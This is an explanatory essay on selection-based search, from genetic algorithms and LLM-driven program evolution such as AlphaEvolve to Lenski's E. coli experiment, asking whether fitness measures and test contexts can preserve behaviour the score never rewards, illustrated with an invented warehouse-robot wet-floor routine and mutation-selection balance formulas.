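# Whether evaluation metrics can capture the contexts that selection-based search must handle

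## Selection, fitness measures and contexts

Selection-based search produces variants of something, scores each one, and uses the better-scoring variants to produce the next round. Natural selection is the oldest case. Engineers use the method to design robot controllers, and mathematicians use it to look for unusual constructions. In the newest systems, a large language model writes the variants.

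Selection-based search keeps the candidates that score best, but the score nearly always measures less than what people want from the result. A robot that did well in its trials, for example, will work in buildings where it was never tested. Biology and statistics are as relevant as computer science to whether any set of measures could cover the situations that the selected candidates must handle.

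### One round of the loop

A *candidate* is a variant under evaluation. Each round starts with variation, which makes new candidates by copying old ones with changes or by combining two parents. During evaluation, each candidate acts and receives a score. Selection then compares the scores and picks the parents for the next round.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a small evolutionary search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. A language model wrote 16 starting programs and then proposed four mutations in each of 12 rounds, for 64 proposals in all. Each run returned the valid program with the highest fitness on 16 traces, the sample cases that every program had to handle. The evolutionary versions kept improving, whereas the best score gained little after the first draws when the experimenters used the same number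 of proposals with plain prompting.

The classical engineering form of the loop is the genetic algorithm. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes how it produces robot controllers, the programs or neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. Each controller in a large population runs a real or simulated robot for a trial period, and a fitness function scores the trial. The algorithm copies the fittest controllers into the next generation with random alterations. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, 2005) reports running the whole process on board Sony's four-legged robots. Each candidate was a list of numbers specifying a gait, and the robot scored each gait with its own sensors. One evolved gait went into the first consumer version of the AIBO robot dog.

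In natural selection, the candidates are organisms. Mutation and recombination supply the variation, and some organisms leave more surviving offspring than others, so their inherited traits become more common. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution to the next generation its fitness. This number describes the process but plays no part in it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), uses a language model in place of the genetic algorithm's random mutation. A user marks the blocks of code that may change and supplies an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers. The system draws a parent program from a database, adds a few other past programs as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. The model outputs an edit. The system applies the edit, runs the resulting program through the evaluation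 function, and stores it with its scores. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all existing systems of this kind share one basic loop, and parent selection typically favours programs with higher scores.

A language model in this role, the *proposer*, reads the code before changing it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that, unlike random character changes, its mutations follow the logic of the parent programs and any expert advice in the prompt. The selection step is unchanged and compares numbers.

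### The scoring rule and the contexts

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) quote one customer, FM Logistic, as saying it improved its warehouse routing by 10.4% over an already well-optimised baseline. The figure is the customer's own and appears on the vendor's page, but it shows that the following invented case is plausible.

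A firm evolves a controller for a warehouse robot. Each candidate drives the robot around a course for an hour, and its score is the number of deliveries minus a penalty for each collision. The starting controller has a routine that slows the robot on wet floors, but all the trials take place on dry floors.

The *fitness measure* is the formula that turns a candidate's performance into the score that selection compares. A *context* is a situation in which a candidate acts and that can change which behaviour is right. A wet floor is a context because a speed that is right on dry concrete may send the robot into a shelf. Slowing on wet floors is *context-dependent behaviour* because it appears, or is useful, only in some contexts. A *test* is one context together with a rule for judging what the candidate did in it. *Unscored behaviour* is behaviour that does not directly change the score.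 Slowing on wet floors is unscored in this search.

The problem arose because the firm left the wet floor out of its evaluation, not because of the formula, which already penalises the collisions that skidding causes.

*EvoX* (2026), which formalises evolution by language models, writes the evaluator as a function that takes a candidate x and returns a score s(x) along with other output. The context has no symbol of its own in that notation. Writing it in, for a score that averages over trials, separates two things:

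s(x) = Σ p(c) · r(x, c)

Here r(x, c) is the scoring rule, the credit that candidate x earns for what it does in context c, and p(c) is the share of trials that take place in c. If p(wet) = 0, no controller's conduct on a wet floor will affect its score, however large the firm makes the collision penalty. Conversely, the firm could run half its trials on wet floors but count only deliveries. A controller that skids, bumps a shelf and carries on would then do well, and slowing down carefully would earn nothing or lose points.

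Natural selection has no written rule, but it operates across a vast range of contexts. A bird's survival depends on frost, drought, infection and hawks, in whatever proportions they occur, and nobody had to anticipate them. A breeder who keeps the same species in a heated shed and selects for egg number has a clear rule but very few contexts. Even natural selection doesn't cover every context, since birds on an island without cats have not been selected for their ability to survive cats.

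In engineered searches, somebody has to choose the fitness measure and the contexts in which candidates are tested. The measure can be quick to write when the goal has an exact definition. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed, on average, up to a few hours of preparation for each. The subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it toward valid solutions. Some desired qualities are hard to express as a formula. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program's simplicity, which a separate language model can grade instead. If a measure omits part of the goal, candidates can score well without meeting that part.

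Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes, which differ in the contexts a program must handle. In "search mode" a program looks for the best construction at one fixed problem size. In "generalizer mode" it has to work at any size and is scored on a range of sizes. They used the second mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. The score was the average normalised size of the set over many large primes or prime powers. In three dimensions this produced a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. In a related experiment AlphaEvolve reproduced a known construction and improved on it slightly. The improvement came from small heuristics that happen to work well for small primes, so the behaviour depended on context, which in this setting is just a number.

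Engineers commonly test the selected candidate on contexts that the search did not use. Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, scored it in a simulator on historical snapshots of the workload, and then tested it on recent snapshots that the search had not used. After deployment, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, consistent with the simulator's results. For a matrix-multiplication routine, they collected realistic input shapes from users, evolved a heuristic on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The heuristic made the routine 23% faster on average.

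Results from other searches have carried over less well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored programs that four evolutionary frameworks had written for programming contests, keeping the tasks the same but using the contests' private test cases. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had risen, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

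These checks are less demanding than the one the warehouse robot faces, because the private cases came from the same contest problem and the fresh snapshots came from the same data centres. Legged robots are a closer parallel to the warehouse robot. Hornby reports that the first gaits to evolve were somewhat sensitive to the robot and environment in which they had evolved, and that only later work produced robust gaits.

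### What the routine costs on a dry floor

Although no dry trial rewards the wet-floor routine, its fate still depends on how it connects to behaviour that does earn points.

An unused routine may not lower a controller's score. Suppose the routine runs only when a sensor detects wheel slip, which never happens on dry floors. Controllers with and without the routine then get identical scores on those floors, so selection does not favor either.

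The routine for slowing on wet floors may waste time. For example, the sensor might misfire on polished concrete, so that the robot brakes needlessly and makes 58 deliveries an hour, while a controller without the routine makes 60. Slowing on wet floors still doesn't affect the score, but the needless braking lowers it, so selection favours controllers that have lost the routine. Losing the routine is a *trade-off*, a change that improves scored behaviour and worsens other behaviour. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy.

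The routine may also share code with cornering. For example, the controller might call the same function, which estimates grip and caps the speed, both on wet floors and in tight turns. Without the function the robot would tip over on dry corners, so selection keeps it. Such a *shared component* (biologists speak of pleiotropy when one gene serves several traits) only partly protects the wet-floor behaviour. An edit that preserved the speed limit on dry corners but broke the response to low grip would pass every trial.

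The firm may not know whether the routine is intact, damaged or gone, because all three cases can produce a score of 60.

### Selection and gradient training

Most neural networks, language models included, learn by gradient training instead. It needs a *loss*, a number for the size of the error, that changes smoothly as the network's parameters change. The training procedure computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every parameter and moves each one a small step downhill:

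θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters and η sets the size of the step. A network with a million parameters gets a million separate corrections each time. Selection works with far less. Picking one candidate out of four supplies at most two bits of information, and the pick does not show which part of the winner made it win.

In return, selection can work when there is no slope to compute, as when the score is a count of collisions or the candidate is a program without one. Nelson and colleagues note that designers of robot controllers often cannot assemble a compact set of training examples for back-propagation, the usual way of computing slopes in a neural network, and give this as a practical reason to evolve the controllers.

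The two methods also differ in what they do to a part that the trials never exercise. Suppose the controller sets the robot's speed by v = v₀ − w·s, where v₀ is the normal speed, s is the reading of the slip sensor and w is how strongly the robot slows. On a dry floor s = 0, so the speed does not depend on w. The slope of the loss in w is then exactly zero, and plain gradient training leaves w unchanged. (Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks all parameters, including w, towards zero.) Random mutation changes w as readily as any other number, and the altered controllers survive as often as the rest because they score the same, so w can drift under selection. If w also governs cornering, either method will adjust it to suit dry corners.

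In practice, selection and gradient descent often appear together. When Novikov and colleagues looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, they started AlphaEvolve from a standard gradient-based program, and AlphaEvolve rewrote parts of it, including the loss and the optimiser. Each evolved program still followed gradients internally, but selection compared programs only by the smallest number of multiplications they reached on each target and how often they reached it from different random starts. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for cosmology algorithms, in which an inner loop tunes a program's numerical settings before the system computes its fitness. Using a language model to propose changes adds a further complication, because the model might keep a wet-floor routine if a comment explains its purpose, or delete it as clutter.

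### Three separate questions

What happens to behaviour that the fitness measure does not score? When some trials include particular contexts, how does a search lose or keep behaviour suited to them? Can any finite set of metrics cover the variation of the real world?

An answer to one of these does not settle the others. The firm could leave wet floors out of its trials and still keep the grip routine, because cornering depends on the same code. It could also add one wet trial in every hundred and lose the routine, if small gains on the ninety-nine dry trials add up to more than the loss on the wet one. Even a complete list of floor conditions, if someone could write one, would not settle how much each condition should count. The robot also won't necessarily fail in a condition missing from the list. If it still has the grip routine, it may well slow down on spilled oil, even if it was never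 tested on oil.

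## What happens to behaviour that the measure does not score

Selection discards only some of the behaviour that it does not score. It actively removes the warehouse robot's wet-floor routine if the routine wastes time on dry floors. A routine that does not affect the score lasts until random edits happen to break it, and one that shares code with cornering may survive or even improve.

Biologists call the slow decay of an unused but harmless function *mutation accumulation*, and they contrast it with trade-offs, in which selection favours the loss. The two can produce identical results. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) asks whether selection or its absence produced the blind cavefish, which we can't tell by looking at the fish. The difference matters in a search because decay takes time and depends on how many mutations arise, while a trade-off can remove a behaviour in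 the first few rounds and will tend to do so again whenever someone repeats the search.

### Damage that costs little or nothing

Take a population of N controllers that all score the same on dry floors. In each generation, every controller has a probability u of picking up an edit that damages the wet-floor routine and changes nothing else, so about N·u damaged copies appear per generation. Some controllers leave several copies and others leave none, purely by luck, and eventually the descendants of a single controller will make up the whole population. Biologists call this random change *drift* and the takeover *fixation*. Since all the controllers score the same, each has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. Damaging edits therefore become fixed at the rate

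N·u × 1/N = u

Population size cancels out. A large population produces more damaged copies, but each of them has a smaller chance of taking over.

Cooper applies this result to bacteria with about one mutation per thousand genome copies. At that rate, about two neutral mutations would become fixed in 2,000 generations and about 20 in 20,000. These would be scattered over a genome of several thousand genes, so most unused functions would remain undamaged for a very long time.

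Damage can also spread by hitchhiking, which is faster. Suppose a controller with a broken wet-floor routine then acquires a shortcut that gains three deliveries an hour. Its descendants take over because of the shortcut, and they all inherit the broken routine.

In a small population, selection may even fail to weed out damage that lowers the score. A standard formula, due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, gives the probability that a single mutant takes over a population of N in which candidates leave offspring in proportion to their scores:

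P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the mutant's relative advantage, which is negative for a harmful mutation. Suppose an edit slows the robot from 60 deliveries an hour to 58, so s is about −0.033. In a population of 20, the slower controller has about a 2.5% chance of taking over, half the 5% chance of an edit with no effect. In a population of 1,000, the chance is practically zero. As a rule of thumb, luck outweighs selection when the disadvantage is about 1/N or less, where N is the population size. A search that keeps only the few highest-scoring candidates is stricter, because any difference in score can decide which ones reproduce, provided the trials aren't noisy.

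Weak selection can also help unscored behaviour persist. A routine that wastes a little time may survive in a small population because controllers that have lost it gain too little advantage to take over reliably.

### Twelve populations fed on glucose

Richard Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment has run long enough for researchers to tell these fates apart. It began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from one ancestral strain. Leiby and Marx (2014) describe the procedure in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. Each population lives in a shaken flask, with glucose as the only carbon source that the ancestor could use. Every day the experimenters move a hundredth of the culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the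 populations had reached 73,500 generations when the laboratory froze them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers also freeze samples regularly, so they can revive an ancestor and test it alongside its descendants.

If we treat this evolution as a search, each cell is a candidate and the flask of glucose is the only intended context. Growth on other foods, such as ribose or maltose, is not scored. Researchers measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with the ancestor, and by 20,000 generations it had risen by about 70%. However, *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, so they do not do better on glucose by every measure.

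Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, asked whether adapting to one environment necessarily causes losses in others, and by what mechanism. Cooper later recalled that a colleague thought the answer was obvious because the experiment had surely selected for streamlined bacteria without their unused functions. But a cell that receives only glucose must build everything else from it, so its construction pathways stay under strong selection. Some of the reactions that break down other foods use the same intermediate chemicals, and these shared components might preserve the ability to use those foods.

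Over the first 2,000 generations, the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it, and a respiration test of the best-studied clone showed 171 relative gains and 32 losses. Losses became more obvious between 2,000 and 20,000 generations.

Biologists could test what had caused the losses of function because six of the 12 populations eventually developed faults in DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If neutral damage causes the losses, these *mutators* should lose many more functions than the other populations, and the losses should build up steadily and differ from one population to the next. If trade-offs cause them, the losses should come early, while adaptation is fastest, and the populations should tend to lose the same functions if similar beneficial mutations arise in each.

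Cooper and Lenski published such a test in 2000. They used commercial plates with 95 carbon sources and a dye that registers the cells' respiration. By 20,000 generations, respiration on many of these sources had fallen sharply. The losses had come early, and many populations shared them. Mutators had lost only slightly more than the other populations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and Lenski inferred that trade-offs were the main cause, which would mean that selection had removed much of the cells' ability to use carbon sources that the measure did not score.

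### Measuring growth instead of respiration

Leiby and Marx went back to the frozen bacteria and measured how fast they grew, using shaken plates and nearly the same medium as the experiment. They mostly chose foods on which respiration had already fallen in many populations, which made them more likely to find declines. Each comparison counted in the table is between one evolved strain and the ancestor on one food. The figures for non-mutators at 20,000 generations and mutators at 50,000 are calculated by subtraction from their totals.

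| Generation | Strains | Faster growth than the ancestor | Slower growth or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | All | 165 | 99 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 20,000 | Non-mutators | 118 | 58 |
| 50,000 | All | 119 | 167 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |
| 50,000 | Non-mutators | 80 | 52 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, growth on other foods had improved more often than it had declined. By 50,000 generations, declines outnumbered improvements, but only because of the seven mutator strains. Five of them had declined on almost every alternative food. Of the other two, one had become a mutator late, and the other had adapted to feeding on material from dead cells.

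The gap between mutators and non-mutators is good evidence that neutral damage caused most of the decline. Both groups had adapted to the same conditions for the same time, so it is hard to see why trade-offs alone would have hurt the mutators so much more. There were some trade-offs, though. All the populations lost the ability to use ribose early on, and growth on maltose tended to weaken or disappear. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that only genetic manipulation, which isolates the effect of each mutation, could settle the cause of a particular loss.

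The researchers tested how the damage might work. Random changes to a protein often make it less stable, and a lower temperature can offset this. At 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, the mutators from generation 50,000 did better relative to the ancestor in 98 comparisons and worse in 37, whereas the non-mutators did better in 56 and worse in 57. In 61 cases, mutators had stopped growing altogether at 37°C, and in 35 of these they grew again at 30°C. Some functions that appeared lost at 37°C were therefore damaged but still present.

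It was harder to predict which functions would decay. Leiby and Marx found no significant relationship between the loss on a food and the number of genes needed to use that food but not glucose. They had expected greater losses where there were more such genes, because random mutations would have more targets. A food's metabolic similarity to glucose didn't predict the changes either.

The disagreement with the earlier study came largely from that study's use of respiration as its measure. Respiration had fallen even on glucose, where the bacteria had demonstrably improved. Of 702 combinations of strain and food, 156 showed respiration without growth and 11 growth without respiration. Even with those cases removed, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate (R² = 0.18). One population had evolved to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not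 use, yet its respiration reading on citrate was no different from that of bacteria that could not feed on it.

Leiby and Marx think the evolved bacteria had become worse at reacting with the dye in the plates, whatever the food. This would look like the same loss in every population, and such shared losses were one of the main arguments for trade-offs. At 20,000 generations, an average of 11.3 of the 12 strains showed reduced respiration on a given food, but only 5.3 showed reduced growth.

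Cooper accepted that growth rate was a more reliable measure of fitness than respiration, and concluded that both mutation accumulation and the side effects of selection had shaped the bacteria's diet. But growth rate doesn't capture every gain in fitness. *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* describes bacteria whose fitness increased without any discernible pattern of faster maximum growth. Similarly, if the warehouse firm checked for the wet-floor routine by counting how often the robot brakes, a robot that braked at the wrong moments could pass.

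### Why unused functions improved

Lucky neutral mutations are the least likely explanation for the improvements on foods that nobody had supplied for decades. If they were the cause, mutators should have gained the most, and the gains should have grown between 20,000 and 50,000 generations. Instead, mutators gained less than the others, and the gains shrank.

Shared components are a more plausible explanation. Leiby and Marx mention mutations in the system that brings glucose into the cell, which also improved growth on other sugars that enter by the same route. Other mutations may have helped the bacteria live in the laboratory medium, whatever they were eating.

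Some of the foods may also have been in the flask after all. The bacteria use up their glucose within a few hours and spend the rest of the day without it. They excrete acetate, and dead cells release other material. Growth on acetate showed the strongest and most widespread improvement by 20,000 generations, so it was probably scored, even though nobody had meant to select for it. In *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023) explain how a similar effect let two types of bacteria coexist in one population for more than 14,000 generations. Bacteria that grow faster on glucose excrete more acetate and are slower to switch to it once the glucose is gone, which leaves room for a slower-growing type that switches sooner.

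The hidden foods weaken the case against the view that selection discards unused functions, since some of the 165 improvements must have been in behaviour that selection did reward. But they can't account for all the evidence, because the non-mutators' record would be hard to explain if selection had been removing most of their unused functions.

Experiments with evolving computer programs avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter decides exactly what earns a reward. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, a widely used platform in which self-replicating programs mutate and compete for memory and processor time. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) started with programs that could perform several logic operations and then rewarded only one, EQU. The descendants lost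 most of the unrewarded operations, but populations from two of the ancestors always kept the operation OR and often became better at it as they became better at EQU.

The experimenters chose those two ancestors because their descendants had kept OR, so the result shows that shared components can preserve unscored behaviour but not how often they do. The protection may also be temporary. Ostrowski and colleagues found that even strongly overlapping genes rarely constrained evolution for long, because new mutations offered ways around the overlap. If a mutation gave the warehouse robot a new way to corner, selection might no longer preserve the function that cornering had shared with the wet-floor routine.

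### Antibiotic resistance in the same bacteria

Antibiotic resistance was also unscored in Lenski's flasks, but it declined for a different reason. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested 15 drugs on bacteria from all 12 populations at 2,000 and 50,000 generations. They recorded the lowest concentration of each drug that stopped visible growth. Resistance had fallen in 201 of the 360 comparisons with the ancestor, risen in 45 and stayed the same in 114. Under a stricter criterion, which required all three test results for an evolved clone to lie above or below every result for the ancestor, there were 180 losses and 18 gains.

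Most of the decline in resistance came early. The concentration needed to stop growth fell by almost half, on average, during the first 2,000 generations, and by only about another quarter during the next 48,000. Mutators had not lost significantly more resistance than the other populations. Both findings point to trade-offs as the main cause. A comparison of six populations with six others could miss a modest difference, but if neutral damage were mainly responsible, a hundredfold difference in mutation rate should have produced a large one, as it had in the growth measurements by 50,000 generations.

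The early beneficial mutations often affected genes for building the cell wall, which several of the drugs attack, so Lamrabet and colleagues suspect that these mutations lowered resistance as a side effect. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, found that mutators had lost no more growth at extreme temperatures than other populations, and they also favoured trade-offs as the explanation for the losses.

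A beneficial mutation is often the loss of a gene's function. *Using TraDIS as a complementary approach to long term evolution* (Milner, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes such mutations as so frequent in evolution experiments that a researcher could save time by starting with a large collection of bacteria in which different genes are already broken. A search that edits programs can also improve a score by deleting code, as when removing the robot's unnecessary braking saves time on every trial.

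All 12 populations fully retained one form of resistance, to streptomycin, after 50,000 generations without the drug. Researchers had deliberately selected for it in a forerunner of the ancestral strain in the 1960s. Streptomycin resistance usually slows growth, but before the experiment began these bacteria had picked up a second mutation that compensated for the slowdown and also made a return to sensitivity harmful. *Adaptations Accumulated under Prolonged Resource Exhaustion Are Highly Transient* explains that compensation is often easier than reversal because mutations at several places can compensate, but only one specific change will undo the original mutation. An old routine in a program can likewise last if later code has come to depend on it.

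The ten-to-one ratio may not apply to other bacteria or conditions. Lamrabet and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Knöppel and colleagues, who grew 52 populations of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* without antibiotics for 500 to 1,000 generations. Resistance fell in only 3 of 520 comparisons and rose in 18. Knöppel and colleagues' experiment was much shorter and used different strains, growth media and drugs, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

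The cause of a loss can even depend on which of two contexts the search rewards. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews an experiment on viruses that had evolved in one of two types of animal cell. When the viruses evolved in the first type, trade-offs best explained their poor performance in the second, but when they evolved in the second, mutation accumulation was the better explanation for their poor performance in the first.

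### More recent measurements

In a 2023 dissertation listed on the LTEE website, Tanush Jagdish used DNA barcodes to track how the same bacteria's adaptation to glucose had affected their fitness in 15 unfamiliar resource environments over 50,000 generations. Some responses were similar across populations and others diverged, and both patterns corresponded to mutations in important metabolic genes. Similar responses are expected from side effects of selection but would not readily arise from random decay alone.

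Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) measured drift in two of the populations. In one, the number of descendants per cell had become much more variable, which made drift 1.5 to 5 times stronger than daily dilution alone would. The N in the 1/N rule is the effective population size, which shrinks as this variation grows. Evolution had therefore raised the size of the disadvantage that could escape selection, though the threshold remained very low because these populations contain millions of cells.

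Some losses are reversible. The bacteria had become better competitors but produced fewer cells from the same food. Van Raay and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse this trade-off by growing cells in separate droplets, where no cell could take another's glucose and a high yield was again an advantage. The bacteria evolved higher yields, and those that had competed longer in shared flasks were no less able to do so.

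### Behaviour that outlasts its use

Animal behaviour can persist long after it stops being useful. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call a behaviour *vestigial* if selection once maintained it but it no longer benefits the animal, whether or not it has weakened. They distinguish relaxed selection, under which the behaviour is merely useless, from reversed selection, under which it is harmful and more likely to be lost.

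Californian ground squirrels that have lived without predatory snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years still show some of their defences against them, though their resistance to snake venom declined much faster. On an island off Baja California, rattlesnakes that have lost a working rattle still shake their tails when people threaten them. Village weavers, African birds that people introduced to Hispaniola, kept rejecting foreign eggs for at least a century or two without the cuckoos that lay them.

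Behaviour that appears only in a particular context uses few resources while that context is absent. A squirrel has to maintain its venom resistance all the time, but it uses no energy on snake defence until it sees something like a snake. This helps explain why selection might not remove the behaviour. Neutral mutations could still damage it, though other uses of the same nerves or senses may protect it. The same applies to the wet-floor routine if it runs only when the robot detects wheel slip.

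Shared circuitry may even preserve behaviour that wastes energy. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song, and several groups of crickets have evolved wings that make no sound. The silent males still move their wings as if singing, which takes energy, and in some of them the effort had not fallen after about 50 generations. The neural networks that drive the movement also drive other behaviours, so mutations that stopped it might do harm elsewhere. Fifty generations is too short a time to reveal much about neutral decay, but the crickets show that selection doesn't always remove a wasteful behaviour quickly. Guppies that researchers had moved to a stretch of water with few predators also showed no reduction in schooling after about 50 generations. In another population, defences against predators had weakened after roughly 100.

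A behaviour can survive even as it serves its function less well. The weavers on Hispaniola kept rejecting foreign eggs, but their own eggs lost the distinctive markings that help them tell the two apart. Similarly, a controller might keep its code for slowing down after the code that detects a wet floor is damaged. An old behaviour may also become useful again. Sticklebacks in lakes with few predators had kept their responses to predators, which may have helped one population adapt when trout arrived.

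Rayner and colleagues chose examples in which behaviour persisted, so their collection can't show how often it does. They note that no quantitative analysis has confirmed that behaviour generally outlasts physical traits, and they cite other cases in which animals lost their defences rapidly.

### How much of the claim survives

Selection tends to discard unscored behaviour that lowers a candidate's score and has no other use. If the behaviour does not lower the score, selection merely stops removing candidates in which it is damaged, so the rate of loss depends on the supply of mutations. In bacteria with normal mutation rates, losses were still not the usual outcome across the foods tested after 50,000 generations on a single sugar.

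Those generation counts don't apply to engineered searches, because a single edit can change far more of a program than one mutation changes of a bacterial genome. For a firm that makes small edits to its controller over a few dozen rounds, a routine that brakes needlessly on polished concrete is probably a bigger risk than neutral decay. If the firm lets a language model rewrite whole sections of the program every round, untested code could break within a few rounds, even when keeping it would have had no downside.

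## How often a context must arise for its behaviour to survive

Suppose the firm learns that some of its warehouses have wet floors and adds a few wet trials to the search. A controller with a broken wet-floor routine now loses points, but only in those few trials. The more often edits break the routine, the more wet trials the firm will need to keep it.

### Damage against selection

As before, u is the chance per generation that an edit breaks the routine in any one controller. Let f be the share of trials that take place on wet floors, and s the fraction of its score that a controller with a broken routine loses there. Averaged over all trials, the broken controller's disadvantage is f·s. Call the share of broken controllers in the population q. While q is small, damage adds about u to it in each generation and selection removes about q·f·s. The two cancel when

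q ≈ u / (f·s)

Geneticists know the ordinary version, with f = 1, as mutation–selection balance. With u = 0.00001 and s = 0.1, the formula gives these shares:

| Share of trials in the context (f) | Defective copies at balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |

Even when only one trial in a thousand is wet, 90% of controllers have a working routine. The formula therefore sets no universal minimum for f. If the firm wants no more than 1% of its controllers to be defective, f must be at least u/(0.01·s), which here is one wet trial in a hundred.

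Program edits can do damage far more often than this. Suppose one edit in a hundred breaks the routine, so u = 0.01, while s is still 0.1. Then a tenth of the controllers are defective even if every trial is wet. If only one trial in ten is wet, f·s equals u. At or below that frequency, selection can't remove damage as fast as it arrives, and intact controllers die out. This assumes that controllers leave copies in proportion to their scores. A search that keeps only its top few candidates could keep the routine at a lower frequency, as long as every candidate faces the wet trial.

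The formula can also fail well above that threshold, because drift outweighs any disadvantage smaller than about 1/N in a population of size N. At f = 0.001 and s = 0.1, f·s is 0.0001, so a population of a few thousand could lose the routine by chance, even though the formula predicts that 90% of copies will work.

Another failure occurs in organisms that carry two copies of each gene. If one working copy is enough, selection acts only on individuals with two defective copies. Memorial University's *Derivation of Mutation / Selection equilibrium* gives the balance between mutation and selection as s·q² = u, where q is the fraction of copies that are defective. Including f gives q = √(u/(f·s)). With the same numbers as before, 1% of copies are defective at f = 1 and about 32% at f = 0.001.

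The balance also takes roughly 1/(f·s) generations to reach, or 10,000 at f = 0.001. A search that starts with intact controllers and runs for 100 generations would have only about one defective copy in 1,000, far below the one in ten that the formula gives. The rarity of the context may therefore hardly matter in a short search with small edits.

Intact copies may also come from outside. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection Mutation and Migration* describes how migration between populations can bring in useful gene variants but also spread badly adapted ones. An archive of past programs can have both effects on a search, because an old program may still contain the working routine but also bring back old faults.

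Finally, the formula assumes that the routine does not lower the score on dry floors. Even a small loss in this common context can matter far more than the damage rate. If the routine lowers the dry-floor score by a fraction c, selection favours keeping it only when f·s is greater than (1 − f)·c. For the robot that brakes needlessly on polished concrete, c is about one-thirtieth. With s = 0.1, wet trials would have to make up more than a quarter of the total for selection to favour the routine.

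### Genes that only some individuals use

Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, worked out the genetic version of this problem. Every individual carries the gene and passes it on, but selection acts on it only in the fraction that express it, or put it to use. This weakens selection on the gene, so harmful mutations accumulate and beneficial ones spread more slowly. A rarely used behaviour is therefore also slow to improve.

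Van Dyken and Wade found that it makes little difference whether a few individuals meet the context in every generation or the whole population meets it occasionally. If everyone meets the context once every g generations, damage adds about g·u to the share of defective copies, q, between encounters, and each encounter removes about q·s. These balance when q = g·u/s, which is the earlier formula with f = 1/g. This holds only while g·u is small. If the context is absent for so long that most copies break, there may be no working copies left for selection to favour when the context returns.

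For some genes, f is known. Fruit-fly mothers supply their eggs with the product of the gene *bicoid*, so selection acts on the gene only in females and f is one half. The formula predicts twice as many defective copies as in a similar gene that both sexes use. *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid* compares the gene's variation with that of a related gene, *zen*, and finds that weaker selection can account for most of the difference. The comparison doesn't require the two genes to differ in s, which is useful because a gene might also vary more if it matters less.

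### How much protection sharing gives

The balance treats the routine as separate, but controllers may also use its code for cornering. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, model sharing and exposure together, which lets us ask how much of one can replace the other.

In their model, an organism has a set of underlying traits, and each trait is a number with a best value. A trait may contribute to a conditional behaviour, which only some contexts call for, and to an ordinary behaviour, which every individual uses. The quantity r is the conditional behaviour's share of the trait's expression:

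r = x_C / (x_A + x_C)

where x_C and x_A measure how strongly the conditional and the ordinary behaviour draw on the trait. At r = 1 the trait serves only the conditional behaviour, and at r = 0.5 it serves both equally. If the trait is off its best value by an amount x, the conditional behaviour is off by r·x and the ordinary one by (1 − r)·x. The fitness of each behaviour is e^(−σs·d²), where d is its error and σs is the strength of selection.

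Everyone expresses the ordinary behaviour, and a fraction f express the conditional one as well, so the two carry weights of 1 and f. The overall strength of selection on the trait is then

S = σs(f·r² + (1 − r)²) / (1 + f)

The population starts with every trait at its best value. Mutation then spreads the values out, and V is their variance. In each generation selection narrows the spread and mutation, with standard deviation σm, widens it again:

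V′ = V / (1 + 2SV) + σm²

When the context does arise, the expected fitness of the conditional behaviour is

(1 + 2σs·r²·V)^(−1/2)

and a perfect population scores 1.

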